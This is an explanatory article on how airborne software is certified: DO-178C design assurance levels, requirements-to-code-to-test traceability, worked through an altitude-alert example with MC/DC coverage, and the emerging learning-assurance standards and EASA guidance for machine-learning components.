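# Avionics assurance methods for AI systems: requirements-to-test traceability and tool qualification

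## How airborne software is approved

Avionics are an aircraft's electronic systems, including its flight controls, cockpit displays and collision-avoidance equipment. Avionics assurance is how a manufacturer shows an aviation authority that those systems are fit to fly. For software, it relies largely on records. Developers link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it (requirements-to-test traceability), and they gather separate evidence for any software tool whose output nobody checks (tool qualification). Regulators, standards committees and researchers are now working out how far these methods apply to machine learning, where a program's behaviour comes from data rather than from instructions written line by line.

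### Applicants, authorities and documents

Airborne software is approved as part of a product, which may be a whole aircraft, an engine, a propeller or a single piece of equipment. The company that builds the product and seeks approval is called the applicant, and it must show compliance. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. Its engineers review the applicant's data and decide whether it is enough.

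The binding US rule for transport-category aeroplanes, which include airliners, is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It requires that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" and never result from a single failure, and it sets looser limits for less severe failures. Guidance covers how to build software that satisfies the rule. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on section 25.1309, refers applicants to a family of industry documents. The circular has no force of law, and applicants may propose other methods.

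SAE International, an engineering society, publishes ARP4754B, on developing aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761A, on assessing their safety. DO-178C covers software and DO-254 covers electronic hardware. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes how the four standards fit together. The safety assessment under ARP4761A informs the system design under ARP4754B, which sets requirements for individual items of software and hardware. Those items are then developed under DO-178C and DO-254 respectively.

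RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, two standards bodies, jointly wrote DO-178C, which is called ED-12C in Europe. The first version appeared in 1982. According to *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, revision B of 1992 was a complete rewrite, while revision C, finished in 2011, was only an update. Much of the structure in use today is therefore more than thirty years old.

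In *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), EASA accepts DO-178C as one means of compliance but does not require it. Applicants may use another method if it meets the same regulations and ensures an equivalent level of software safety, and if EASA approves it for the particular product. Applicants who follow DO-178C know in advance what the authority will want to see and avoid having to make the case for a different method.

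### From a failure condition to an assurance level

Before anyone writes software, safety engineers list what each aircraft system does, consider how each function could go wrong, and grade the consequences for the aeroplane, its occupants and its crew. Each such outcome is called a failure condition. The definition takes into account the phase of flight, adverse weather and other external events, because the same fault can be harmless in cruise and deadly on approach.

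The grade limits how often the condition may occur. It also leads to a design assurance level (DAL), which sets how much evidence the applicant must produce. The term in DO-178C is "software level", and engineers often just write "Level A", for example. The table below combines the FAA's severity classes and probabilities with the number of DO-178C objectives at each level, as counted by Rapita Systems, a company that sells software verification tools.

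| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | DAL | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aeroplane | On the order of 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | On the order of 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload; possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
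| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | On the order of 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E | 0 |

Luettig and colleagues grade the possible failures of ADIMA, a small experimental system that uses neural networks to recognise which device is connected to an aircraft's electronics from how the device's voltage changes with current. If ADIMA detects nothing, the cabin lights stay dark, which has no safety effect because the emergency lights suffice. Losing the emergency lights in the same way is hazardous. Confusing the colours of two LEDs is a small inconvenience, but recording a broken LED as healthy is a major failure condition because the lamp is out while the system records it as lit. Driving another device as though it were an LED is catastrophic because it could start a fire. They put the emergency lighting at DAL A and the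 cabin lighting at DAL D, although both use the same detection method. The level depends on what a program is used for, so the same code can need far more evidence in one use than in another.

The level given to an item of software also depends on the surrounding design. Under ARP4754A, the edition before the present one, engineers first give a level to each function and then to each item of hardware or software that carries it out. In the second step, they take account of redundancy and other protection in the architecture. *AFE 87* (2020) summarises this procedure. The report comes from a project by the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research consortium, in which engineers from Airbus, Boeing, NASA, the FAA and several suppliers took part.

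### Why software has no failure rate

The probabilities in the table limit how often a failure condition may arise on the aircraft. The calculation of that frequency includes no separate probability for software failure. DO-178C sets no failure rate for software either, so DAL A does not mean that a program fails less than once in a billion hours.

The FAA distinguishes a failure, an occurrence after which a component no longer works as intended, from a development error, a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Engineers can estimate the rates at which pumps and circuits fail and combine them in a fault tree, a diagram for working out how component failures lead to a failure condition. A mistake in a program, however, is present in every copy from the first flight and takes effect whenever the program receives the inputs that trigger it.

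Engineers have traditionally found errors in simple systems by exhaustive testing and direct inspection. The FAA acknowledges that this may not be feasible for complex or highly integrated systems, either because nobody can determine all the system's possible states or because there would be too many tests to run. For these systems it accepts development assurance instead, meaning planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors.

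AVSI's contributors describe the treatment of software in safety assessment as purely qualitative. They say it assumes that developing an item to its assigned development assurance level (DAL) gives enough confidence to rule out a software design error as a contributor to a hazard. They think this is arguably justified for conventional software because existing techniques have proved very effective at limiting design errors. A DAL reflects how much scrutiny a program has had, and nobody has measured a corresponding failure rate, such as one in a billion hours.

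### Objectives, independence and evidence

An objective in DO-178C is a result the applicant must show, for instance that the source code complies with its detailed requirements. The document also describes activities for meeting the objectives and the evidence that they have been met. The objectives matter more than the activities, because an applicant may substitute other activities with the authority's consent. For this reason, Holloway and Graydon left the activities out almost entirely when they reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C.

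Of the 71 objectives, 43 concern verification, according to Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*. The rest cover planning, development, configuration management (controlling which version of each item is in use), quality assurance and dealings with the certification authority.

The largest step between levels, by far, is from DAL D to DAL C, which adds 36 objectives. At DAL D, developers treat the program more or less as a closed box. They show that its high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, faithfully refine the system requirements, and that the finished code meets them, tolerates abnormal inputs and runs properly on the target computer. Most of the work added at DAL C concerns the program's internals, namely low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, the software's architecture and the source code. EASA likewise excludes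 the design description and source code of DAL D software from the type design data, which define the approved product.

DAL B adds seven more objectives. According to Holloway and Graydon, six concern verifiability and compatibility with the target computer, and the seventh is a stricter measure of structural coverage (how much of the code the tests have exercised). The two objectives that appear only at DAL A concern confidence in the evidence already gathered.

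Counting objectives understates the difference between C and B, because B also requires much more independence. An objective "with independence" requires someone other than the person who produced an item to verify it, as Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains. Holloway and Graydon list ten objectives, excluding those on structural coverage, that gain this requirement at DAL B. They include checking that high-level requirements comply with system requirements, that algorithms are accurate, and that source code complies with low-level requirements. Independence helps because a programmer who has misread a requirement will probably misread it again when reviewing the code, while a second reader may not.

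The evidence consists of life-cycle data. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own certification engineers, lists 22 items, including plans, coding standards, requirements, source code, test results, problem reports and trace data (the recorded links between all of these). In one of the plans, the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, the applicant tells the authority how it intends to satisfy the objectives. The applicant submits a minimum set of the data and must provide any of the rest on request.

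Holloway and Graydon found that neither DO-178C nor its official explanatory companion usually explains why a set of objectives is sufficient. At DAL D, for example, developers must show that high-level requirements are compliant, accurate, consistent and traceable to system requirements, but the text doesn't explain why those properties are enough. This does little harm for familiar software, but anyone who wants to replace an objective that doesn't fit a new technology first has to work out what the objective was for.

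### Validation and verification

Aviation engineers distinguish validation, which checks that the requirements are complete and correct, from verification, which checks that the item meets them. The FAA expects development assurance to include both, and passing one doesn't guarantee passing the other. For example, if a requirement gives the wrong threshold for a stall warning, software that implements it faithfully can pass verification, including every test based on that requirement, and still sound the warning too late.

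DO-178C deals mainly with verification. The software's requirements come from the system process, where engineers validate them. Holloway and Graydon count this among the scheme's foundations, because DO-178C leaves safety analysis to a separate process and its argument works only if that process has supplied valid requirements. When software developers introduce new requirements during design ("derived requirements"), they must pass them back to the safety assessors, because a detail that looks harmless to a programmer could create a hazard for the aircraft.

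### Neural networks, language models and agents

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Its units, called neurons, are arranged in layers, and the outputs of each layer are the inputs to the next. A neuron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the products and one further number, the bias, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns any negative sum into zero, so a neuron with inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ outputs max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*). The networks that researchers built for ACAS Xu, an airborne collision-avoidance system, are small, with five inputs, five outputs and 300 neurons in between. Networks that interpret camera images are much larger.

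Training is the process that sets the weights. In supervised learning, the most common form, developers collect examples labelled with the right answers, measure how far the network's outputs are from those answers, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights gradually to reduce the error. They hold back other examples to check how the network performs on data not used in training. Machine-learning developers often call one of these checks "validation", which is unrelated to validating requirements. Inference is using the finished network, with its weights fixed, to compute an output for each new input.

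AVSI's contributors expected the first machine learning in commercial aviation to be fully trained before certification, with its weights frozen under configuration control. They recommended that any retrained version be certified again before it reaches the fleet. A frozen network runs on the aircraft as ordinary arithmetic, and existing standards can cover the code that performs it. The weights are a problem because no engineer chose each one to satisfy a written requirement.

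A language model is a large neural network trained on text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. It produces an answer by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting again. The software around the model usually picks each token at random according to the predicted probabilities, so the same request can produce different answers.

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command-line shell or a web browser. A surrounding program carries out the action specified in the model's output, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Each step depends on what earlier steps found or changed, so two runs that start from the same instruction can do quite different things.

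## What tracing requirements to code and tests establishes

Engineers write each line of conventional avionics software to satisfy a requirement, so they can record which requirement each line was written for. DO-178C calls these records trace data. Trace data can take any form that shows the links, such as a table (a traceability matrix), a naming convention or references inside the documents and code.

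Traceability between requirements and code is bidirectional when every requirement is linked to at least one piece of code and every piece of code is linked to at least one requirement. One requirement may need several pieces of code, and one piece of code may serve several requirements. A requirement with no link points to a missing function, while code with no link points to an unintended function, meaning behaviour outside the requirements.

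### From system requirement to code and to test result

A simplified altitude alert shows how the links work. It starts with a system requirement, SYS-7, to warn the pilots when the aircraft leaves the altitude they have selected. The software team refines this into a high-level requirement, HLR-21, to sound the alert if the aircraft is more than 300 feet above or below the selected altitude while altitude hold is on. A designer then writes a low-level requirement, LLR-58, in enough detail to code from: set Alert to true when A and (B or C) is true, and otherwise to false. A means altitude hold is on, B means the aircraft is more than 300 feet too high, and C means it is more than 300 feet too low.

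The programmer produces four lines, which the computer runs many times a second:

```
1  if Reading_Valid then Altitude := Reading; end if;
2  Alert := False;
3  if A and (B or C) then Alert := True; end if;
4  if Altitude < 500 then Alert := False; end if;
```

Lines 2 and 3 implement LLR-58. Line 1 ignores altitude readings that the sensor has marked invalid. Line 4 silences the alert below 500 feet. The programmer added that line during flight trials to stop a nuisance warning and forgot to remove it.

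A second chain of links runs from requirements to tests. A test case states the inputs and the expected result, for example "altitude hold on, 500 feet too high, alert expected". A test procedure gives the steps or script for running it on the test equipment. A test result records what happened. Engineers need all of these links because a test case with no procedure has never been run, and if the result is missing, the test may have run and failed.

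*Software Traceability Matrix Review Checklist* (2023), a template for reviewers of trace data, lists six links and cites the DO-178C section each is based on. The table shows where each link applies.

| Link, in both directions | DALs |
|---|---|
| System requirement and high-level requirement | A, B, C, D |
| High-level requirement and low-level requirement | A, B, C |
| Low-level requirement and source code | A, B, C |
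| Software requirement and test case | A, B, C; at D, high-level requirements only |
| Test case and test procedure | As above |
| Test procedure and test result | As above |

DAL D does not require tracing through low-level requirements and source code. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) find that the development objectives for both start at DAL C. Holloway and Graydon list trace data, along with test cases, procedures and results, as part of the evidence at DAL D that the finished program meets its high-level requirements.

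NASA requires projects in most of its software classes to trace software requirements to system hazards, a link that is not among these six. These classes apply to NASA's own software and are not the same as DALs. Under DO-178C, software requirements connect to hazards indirectly, through the system requirements and the safety assessment behind them.

### What each direction catches

The trace table for the altitude alert looks like this:

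| Item | Link up | Link down |
|---|---|---|
| SYS-7: warn pilots on leaving the selected altitude | Aircraft-level requirements | HLR-21 |
| HLR-21: alert beyond 300 feet while altitude hold is on | SYS-7 | LLR-58; test cases 1–4 |
| LLR-58: Alert is true when A and (B or C) | HLR-21 | Lines 2 and 3; test cases 1–4 |
| LLR-59 (derived): keep the last valid altitude if a reading is invalid | None; reason recorded | Line 1; test case 5 |
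| Line 4: no alert below 500 feet | None | – |

An engineer checking downward looks for gaps in the right-hand column. If LLR-58 had no code beside it, the alert would be missing from the program, and if it had no test case, nobody would have checked that it works. When checking upward, the engineer looks for gaps in the middle column and finds one at line 4. No requirement mentions 500 feet, and nobody has recorded a reason for the line.

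NASA's software engineering handbook calls design elements without a source requirement "orphans". The project team and its assurance staff discuss whether each one is necessary, and if it is, they add the missing requirement. For line 4, someone would have to propose a requirement that the alert stay silent below 500 feet, and other engineers would review it. They would probably reject it, because on a helicopter searching at a selected altitude of 400 feet, line 4 would suppress the alert even as the aircraft sank to 90 feet.

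DAL D does not require the upward trace from code, so line 4 could remain in the program. A requirements-based test would expose it only if the tester happened to choose an altitude below 500 feet.

Engineers also use the links when something changes or fails. EASA expects developers who modify approved software to analyse how the change affects requirements, design and code. If the margin shrinks from 300 to 200 feet, engineers can follow the links from HLR-21 to LLR-58, lines 2 and 3, and test cases 1 to 4, and must re-examine them all. NASA points out that a test engineer can also trace upward from a failed test to see whether an incomplete or unclear requirement caused the defect.

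### Derived requirements

LLR-59 has no parent in the table, but it is legitimate because it is a derived requirement, one that either does not trace directly to a higher requirement or adds behaviour beyond what that requirement specifies. Neither SYS-7 nor HLR-21 covers a bad altitude reading, but the program has to handle one, and the designer chose to keep the last good value.

Nearly every program needs such decisions. EASA recommends that developers identify foreseeable sources of error, such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow and corrupted memory, and specify the protection against each in the high-level or low-level requirements. Much of that protection will trace to no system requirement, because it depends on how the software works internally. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide for developers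 and certifiers, explains that if developers leave such details out of the requirements, there will probably be no requirements-based tests for them, and an engineer who checks that every requirement has a test will find nothing wrong.

LLR-59 also shows why derived requirements have to go back to the safety assessors. If the altitude sensor fails permanently while the aircraft is level, the program will keep comparing the selected altitude with a frozen reading, and the aircraft could descend a thousand feet without an alert. A programmer might see LLR-59 as a way to handle a brief glitch, but a safety assessor would ask how long the program may use the old value, and might insist on a two-second limit and a failure message to the pilots.

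DO-178C relies on a separate safety process to supply valid requirements. Derived requirements add to the program's behaviour after the safety assessors have examined the original set, so the assessors have to examine these too.

### Structural coverage

Engineers write tests from the requirements, then check those tests in the two steps that Hayhurst and colleagues describe. They first confirm that every requirement has adequate tests, covering both normal and abnormal conditions. They then run the tests and measure structural coverage. Code that no requirements-based test reaches may indicate a missing test, a missing requirement or an unintended function.

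DO-178C uses three main measures, each stricter than the one before:

- Statement coverage, at DALs A to C, means that the tests have run every statement at least once.
- Decision coverage, at DALs A and B, means that every decision has come out both true and false. A decision is a whole true-or-false expression, such as A and (B or C).
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), at DAL A only, adds that each condition in a decision has taken both values and has been shown to affect the outcome on its own. A condition is a part with no "and", "or" or "not" in it, such as A.

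Decision coverage and MC/DC also require the tests to use every point of entry to and exit from the program.

For line 3 of the altitude alert, a single test with altitude hold on and the aircraft too high gives full statement coverage, because the program evaluates the decision and sets Alert to true. The test would pass even if the programmer had typed "or" in place of "and", so that the alert sounded whenever altitude hold was on. Adding a test with the aircraft at the right altitude makes the decision false, which gives decision coverage and exposes that mistake. But neither test has the aircraft too low, so the pair cannot distinguish A and (B or C) from A and B.

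MC/DC requires four tests here. With a selected altitude of 10,000 feet, they could be:

| Test case | Altitude hold | Altitude (feet) | A | B | C | Expected alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | 10,500 | True | True | False | True |
| 2 | On | 9,500 | True | False | True | True |
| 3 | On | 10,000 | True | False | False | False |
| 4 | Off | 10,500 | False | True | False | False |

Test cases 1 to 4 set A, B and C to TTF, TFT, TFF and FTF, where T is true and F is false. Between test cases 1 and 3 only B changes, and the alert changes with it, so B affects the outcome on its own. Test cases 2 and 3 show the same for C, and test cases 1 and 4 for A.

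A decision with *n* separate inputs needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For the altitude alert, that would be eight tests, two of which are impossible because the aircraft cannot be too high and too low at once. Hayhurst and colleagues report that in five pieces of DAL A avionics from 1995, about four-fifths of the roughly 20,000 logical expressions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. With 36 inputs, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while testing every combination takes about 69 billion, or some 22 years at 100 tests a second.

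MC/DC checks the logic of a decision but not the numbers inside its conditions. All four tests would pass even if the programmer had typed 400 feet instead of 300, because the altitudes they use are either 500 feet off or exactly right. Hayhurst and colleagues therefore recommend at least three tests for any numerical comparison, with values just below, at and just above the limit. For "more than 300 feet too high", the tests could use 10,299, 10,300 and 10,301 feet, and only the last should trigger the alert.

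None of the four tests takes the aircraft below 500 feet, so the instruction in line 4 that silences the alert never runs, and the statement-coverage report flags it. An engineer under pressure could close the gap by reading the code and writing a test that expects no alert at 400 feet. The test would pass and coverage would rise to 100%, but the test's expected result would have been copied from the programmer's mistake.

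Under DO-178C, tests used to meet the coverage objectives, including any extra ones, must be written from requirements rather than from the code. Under HLR-21, a test with a selected altitude of 800 feet and an actual altitude of 400 feet should produce an alert. Line 4 suppresses the alert, so the test fails and exposes the defect.

Coverage analysis and the upward trace overlap, but neither replaces the other. Suppose the programmer had instead left in a line that adds one to a counter on every pass through the program. Every test would run that line, so the coverage report would look normal. Only the upward trace would reveal that no requirement mentions a counter. Coverage analysis also cannot find missing code. If line 3 said only A and B, test cases 1, 3 and 4 would give complete MC/DC of the faulty line. Only test case 2 would expose the fault, and that test exists because HLR-21 mentions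 flying too low.

At DALs A to C, the tests must also exercise data coupling (how components depend on one another's data) and control coupling (how they affect one another's execution). EASA says the two need separate analyses. The compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, can add instructions. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests covering every statement of some logic-heavy source code may reach 75% or less of the compiled statements. At DAL A, developers must verify any compiled instructions that they cannot trace directly to the source.

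All of these measures rely on a program's behaviour being visible in its statements and branches, which is not the case for a neural network.

### Dead, extraneous and deactivated code

When coverage analysis finds code that the tests have not run, engineers have to decide what kind of code it is, because the remedy depends on the kind.

Dead code exists because of a development error and cannot run in any operational configuration. An example is a line that plays a test tone when B and C are both true. No test could reach it, because the aircraft would have to be too high and too low at the same time. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* gives errors in the algorithm and leftovers from an abandoned approach as typical causes.

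Extraneous code is any code or data that traces to no requirement, including dead code. Line 4 is extraneous but not dead, because it runs whenever the aircraft is low enough. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) lists extraneous code among the gaps and new topics that revision C addressed. Developers normally remove extraneous code and then work out whether they must repeat any tests.

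Deactivated code traces to a requirement, but by design it either never runs or runs only in certain configurations. For example, the manufacturer might sell the same altitude alert to operators who fly in metres, with a hardware setting that selects metres or feet. On an aircraft set to feet, the metric code is deactivated, and developers may leave it in place if they can show that it will stay off. Johnson's *Software Development* reproduces DO-178B's list of design data, which includes a description of how the design prevents deactivated code from being enabled on the target computer.

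NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* puts unreachable branches, unused functions and unused configurations under one heading, but an avionics engineer would need to know whether each one traces to a requirement before deciding whether it could stay in the software.

### What a complete matrix cannot show

The altitude alert could be wrong even if every requirement and every line of code for it had its trace links. If 300 feet is too wide a margin, the team will trace that margin to code and tests, and the tests will pass, as with the mistaken threshold for a stall warning. Accidents have happened in which software did what its requirements specified.

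A requirement may also be missing. HLR-21 does not cover what happens when the pilots select a new altitude with altitude hold on. If the new altitude is more than 300 feet away, the alert will sound at once, before the aircraft has had time to climb or descend. The matrix shows no gap, because it has rows only for requirements that were written. Holloway and Graydon found no objective in DO-178C that directly requires evidence that the high-level or low-level requirements are complete.

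Links can be wrong too. Someone tidying the table might link line 4 to LLR-58 because both concern the value of Alert. The gap would disappear from the table, and a program that counts missing links would report none. A test case might also be linked to LLR-58 and run line 3 without checking whether the alert sounded. The questions in the *Software Traceability Matrix Review Checklist* cover whether the links exist, whether they are detailed enough where developers use models, and whether the records are under configuration control, but not whether a linked item satisfies the requirement.

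DO-178C has separate objectives for showing that high-level requirements trace to system requirements and that they comply with them. Further objectives cover whether the source code complies with the low-level requirements and whether the test procedures are correct. A reviewer who compared line 4 with LLR-58 would see that they conflict, since LLR-58 makes no exception for low altitude. The link identifies the two items to compare, but the reviewer has to read both to find out whether they agree.

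## Learning assurance and the rules being written for trained components

In 2019 EUROCAE and SAE International set up a joint committee (EUROCAE WG-114/SAE G-34) to write a standard for aircraft equipment that contains trained models. Before drafting any objectives, the committee examined whether existing standards were adequate for this equipment. It published its findings in April 2021 as the *Statement of Concerns* (EUROCAE ER-022/SAE AIR6988).

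### Gaps in the existing standards

The committee reviewed the standards for aerospace systems, software and hardware and asked whether they were compatible with the way developers typically build machine learning, according to SAE International's *SAE AIR6988*, the catalogue entry for the statement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, summarise the six problems it raised:

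- The standards for systems, software and hardware make no provision for specifications that consist of data, or for the uncertainty that comes with probabilistic design.
- Requirements capture, traceability and design description all assume that someone has written the design down.
- A model is only as good as its training data, and gaps in the data can lead to unintended behaviour.
- Conventional validation and verification are poorly suited to predicting or detecting that behaviour.
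- Designers and users may be unable to interpret a model's outputs or justify them.
- The conventional systems around the model have to work with outputs that are right only with a certain probability, which affects safety assessment, monitoring and logging.

A network has no counterpart to LLR-58, the low-level requirement behind the altitude alert's code. Cofer (2023), an engineer at the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, called the traceability objectives irrelevant to machine learning because neither a network's weights nor the lines of code that run it represent design choices that trace to specific requirements.

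A gap in the training data resembles a missing requirement but is harder to spot. Suppose the written requirements for a runway detector mention snow, but none of the training images show it. A reviewer who reads only the requirements will find nothing wrong, yet the detector may fail on snow-covered runways.

### Learning assurance and the machine learning constituent

Learning assurance is the main response to these problems. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* traces the framework to a joint study by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company. EASA defines learning assurance as planned and systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected "errors in a data-driven learning process". The trained component must then satisfy its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise, and be robust.

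The first half of the definition closely follows the one for development assurance, but replaces requirements, design and implementation with the learning process. Errors in a learning process can be quite unlike programming mistakes. For example, an assistant might label a taxiway as a runway in 200 images, or pictures from one flight might end up in both the training and test data, so the network scores well on scenes nearly identical to those it was trained on.

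The second half has no equivalent in DO-178C. If the altitude alert fails to sound once when it should, the software has a defect, but a network's requirement normally allows a stated number of wrong answers. Generalisation means performing well on inputs that were not in the training data, and robustness means coping with noise, small disturbances and adverse conditions.

Engineers also have to decide where the trained part of a system begins and ends. The committee calls this part the machine learning constituent. It consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run, in hardware, software or both, and engineers assure it as a single unit. The data processing is included because a network trained on images of one size and brightness may perform badly if the aircraft's software prepares new images differently.

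*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by the SAE International and EUROCAE committee, shows two arrangements. The constituent may contain several software and hardware items, some of them conventional, or it may be one part of a single item, such as a small network inside a larger program. In both cases, conventional system engineering ends and the machine learning process begins at the constituent's boundary.

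### The W-shaped process, step by step

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from system requirements to code, then up the right side from tests of small pieces to tests of the whole system, checking each level against the requirements at the same height. Learning assurance adds another V for data and training, which makes a W. EASA draws the added V underneath the conventional one. In the committee's version, the machine-learning V comes first and leads into a second V for implementation and integration.

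Suppose a company wants a network to estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway using a forward-facing camera, as a cross-check on satellite navigation.

**System requirements and safety.** The safety assessment is largely the same as for any other equipment. Engineers consider what would happen if the network's estimate were wrong or missing, and assign a DAL, such as C. They also set the operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the network is meant to work, which here might be daylight approaches between three miles and half a mile from the runway.

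**Requirements for the constituent.** The team turns the system's needs into measurable requirements, such as an error of no more than 5% on at least 99% of images, and then validates them. During validation, a careful reviewer would object to this example, because a network could meet it while exceeding the 5% limit on every image of one approach in a hundred.

**Data management.** The team decides what counts as good data, collects and labels the images, and divides them into training, validation and test sets. EASA expects developers to check that the data are complete, accurate, correctly labelled and suited to the intended conditions. Developers also record how they produced each version of the model from its data, so that engineers can look for the cause of an anomaly.

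**Model design.** Developers choose the network's structure, train it and tune it. They do this on the ground, usually on far more powerful computers than an aircraft carries. If applicants want to rely on the training software to produce a sound model, EASA expects them to qualify it, but prefers that they rely on it as little as possible.

To verify the model, the team checks the datasets, the description of the data processing and the trained network against their requirements. The team also measures the network's performance on independent data that reflect the conditions of use. EASA's guidance also calls for generalisation bounds, which are calculated limits on how much worse the network may do on new inputs.

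In the implementation step, software engineers build a version of the network for the aircraft's computer. They may store the weights with fewer digits to save memory, which slightly changes the outputs, and they must show that the conversion has not degraded the model. From this step on, DO-178C applies to the software and DO-254 to the hardware. The committee left both standards unchanged.

**Integration.** Tests under DO-178C can show that the code multiplies and adds as specified, but Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that these tests cannot show whether the installed network performs as well as the trained one. Engineers have to assess that after integrating the network into the wider software or system, and then finish with ordinary system-level verification.

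The W-shaped process therefore restores conventional traceability for some of its steps. Once developers have a fixed description of the trained network, they can trace code to it line by line, as they would to low-level requirements. A complete set of those links would show that the aircraft runs the network the developers trained. Evidence on whether the network estimates distance correctly has to come from the earlier steps, and it is mostly about data and statistics.

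The FAA examined the W-shaped process in a joint research project with Daedalean on a visual landing aid for small aircraft. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* reports that the aid recognised runways in flight tests whether or not they had appeared in its training. This is encouraging for the aid, but one successful system is weak evidence for the process, since the same engineers might have done as well without it.

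### The draft standard, ED-324/ARP6983

The committee is turning this process into a standard, which will be ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It will cover equipment for air traffic management and for aircraft, crewed or uncrewed. The first issue is deliberately limited to supervised learning that is complete before the equipment enters service, and to levels up to DAL C. Applicants still have to carry out the usual hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the assessment leads to DAL A or B. The number of objectives and the records they require vary with the effect on safety.

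In the ADIMA example, this limit would allow the cabin lighting (DAL D) and exclude the emergency lighting (DAL A). The committee presents the limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the committee's members have not agreed on initial guidance for DAL A or B. Research on the higher levels continues separately. For example, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), an FAA-sponsored study by GE, argues from broad properties of the system instead of a fixed list of objectives.

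In its presentation, the committee treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also calls its approach performance-based, with thresholds and accepted errors. These are compatible if "correct" means meeting the agreed threshold. A distance estimator that is badly wrong on 1% of images would then count as correct under a 99% requirement, and the rest of the aircraft would have to tolerate the errors.

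The first issue does not cover information security or human factors, although the committee has set up subgroups for both. The committee plans to cover more kinds of machine learning in a second issue, including reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score.

Issue 1 still appears to be unpublished as of early October 2026, after several delays. In December 2024 SAE International expected the committee to finish in 2025. The first SAE ballot on the draft closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August, when the committee was planning a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* put publication in the third quarter of 2026. EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

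The 1,800 ballot comments do not prove deep disagreement, because a comment can be anything from a spelling correction to a rejection of the whole approach. EUROCAE reports strong agreement on the technical content since its consultation. Applicants will have to wait longer for the supporting information and worked examples to help them use the standard. EUROCAE's target for these is June 2027.

### EASA's concept papers and proposed rules

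EASA published its first concept paper on machine learning in 2021, without waiting for the standard, and the current one, Issue 02, in March 2024. Issue 02 contains objectives for learning assurance and, for some of them, describes how EASA expects applicants to meet them.

The concept papers sort applications into levels by how people and the system share the work. At Level 1 the system assists a person, for example by suggesting a radio frequency to a pilot. At Level 2 it cooperates with people and may make decisions or take actions under their oversight. Level 3 is advanced automation, with little or no human intervention during operation. These levels are separate from DALs, so a Level 1 system could still need a high DAL if following its bad advice would put a pilot in serious danger.

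What EASA calls AI assurance includes learning assurance and explainability, the ability to give people understandable and relevant information about how the system reaches its results. Developers and certifiers need enough detail to investigate faults, while pilots need an explanation they can use in the time available. EASA also expects the system to record data for in-service monitoring and accident investigation.

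EASA describes Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives, but not definitive guidance, and warns that following it does not guarantee approval. It is not a regulation and takes effect through individual projects, where EASA can cite it in a Certification Review Item, a document that records how one applicant will deal with a particular certification question.

EASA's limits for early projects are similar to those in the draft standard. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only offline supervised learning, and no machine learning constituent may include items at DAL A or B. The network must meet all the requirements of the level the safety process assigns it, and an applicant cannot claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

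Issue 03 is still a proposal. EASA released it on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says it completes the technical scope of the agency's current AI plan. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (programs that work with explicit rules and logic) and Level 3 applications, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

EASA is also writing formal rules. Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, contains general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems at Levels 1 and 2. The comment period closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular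 areas of aviation. EASA planned it for 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* (2025).

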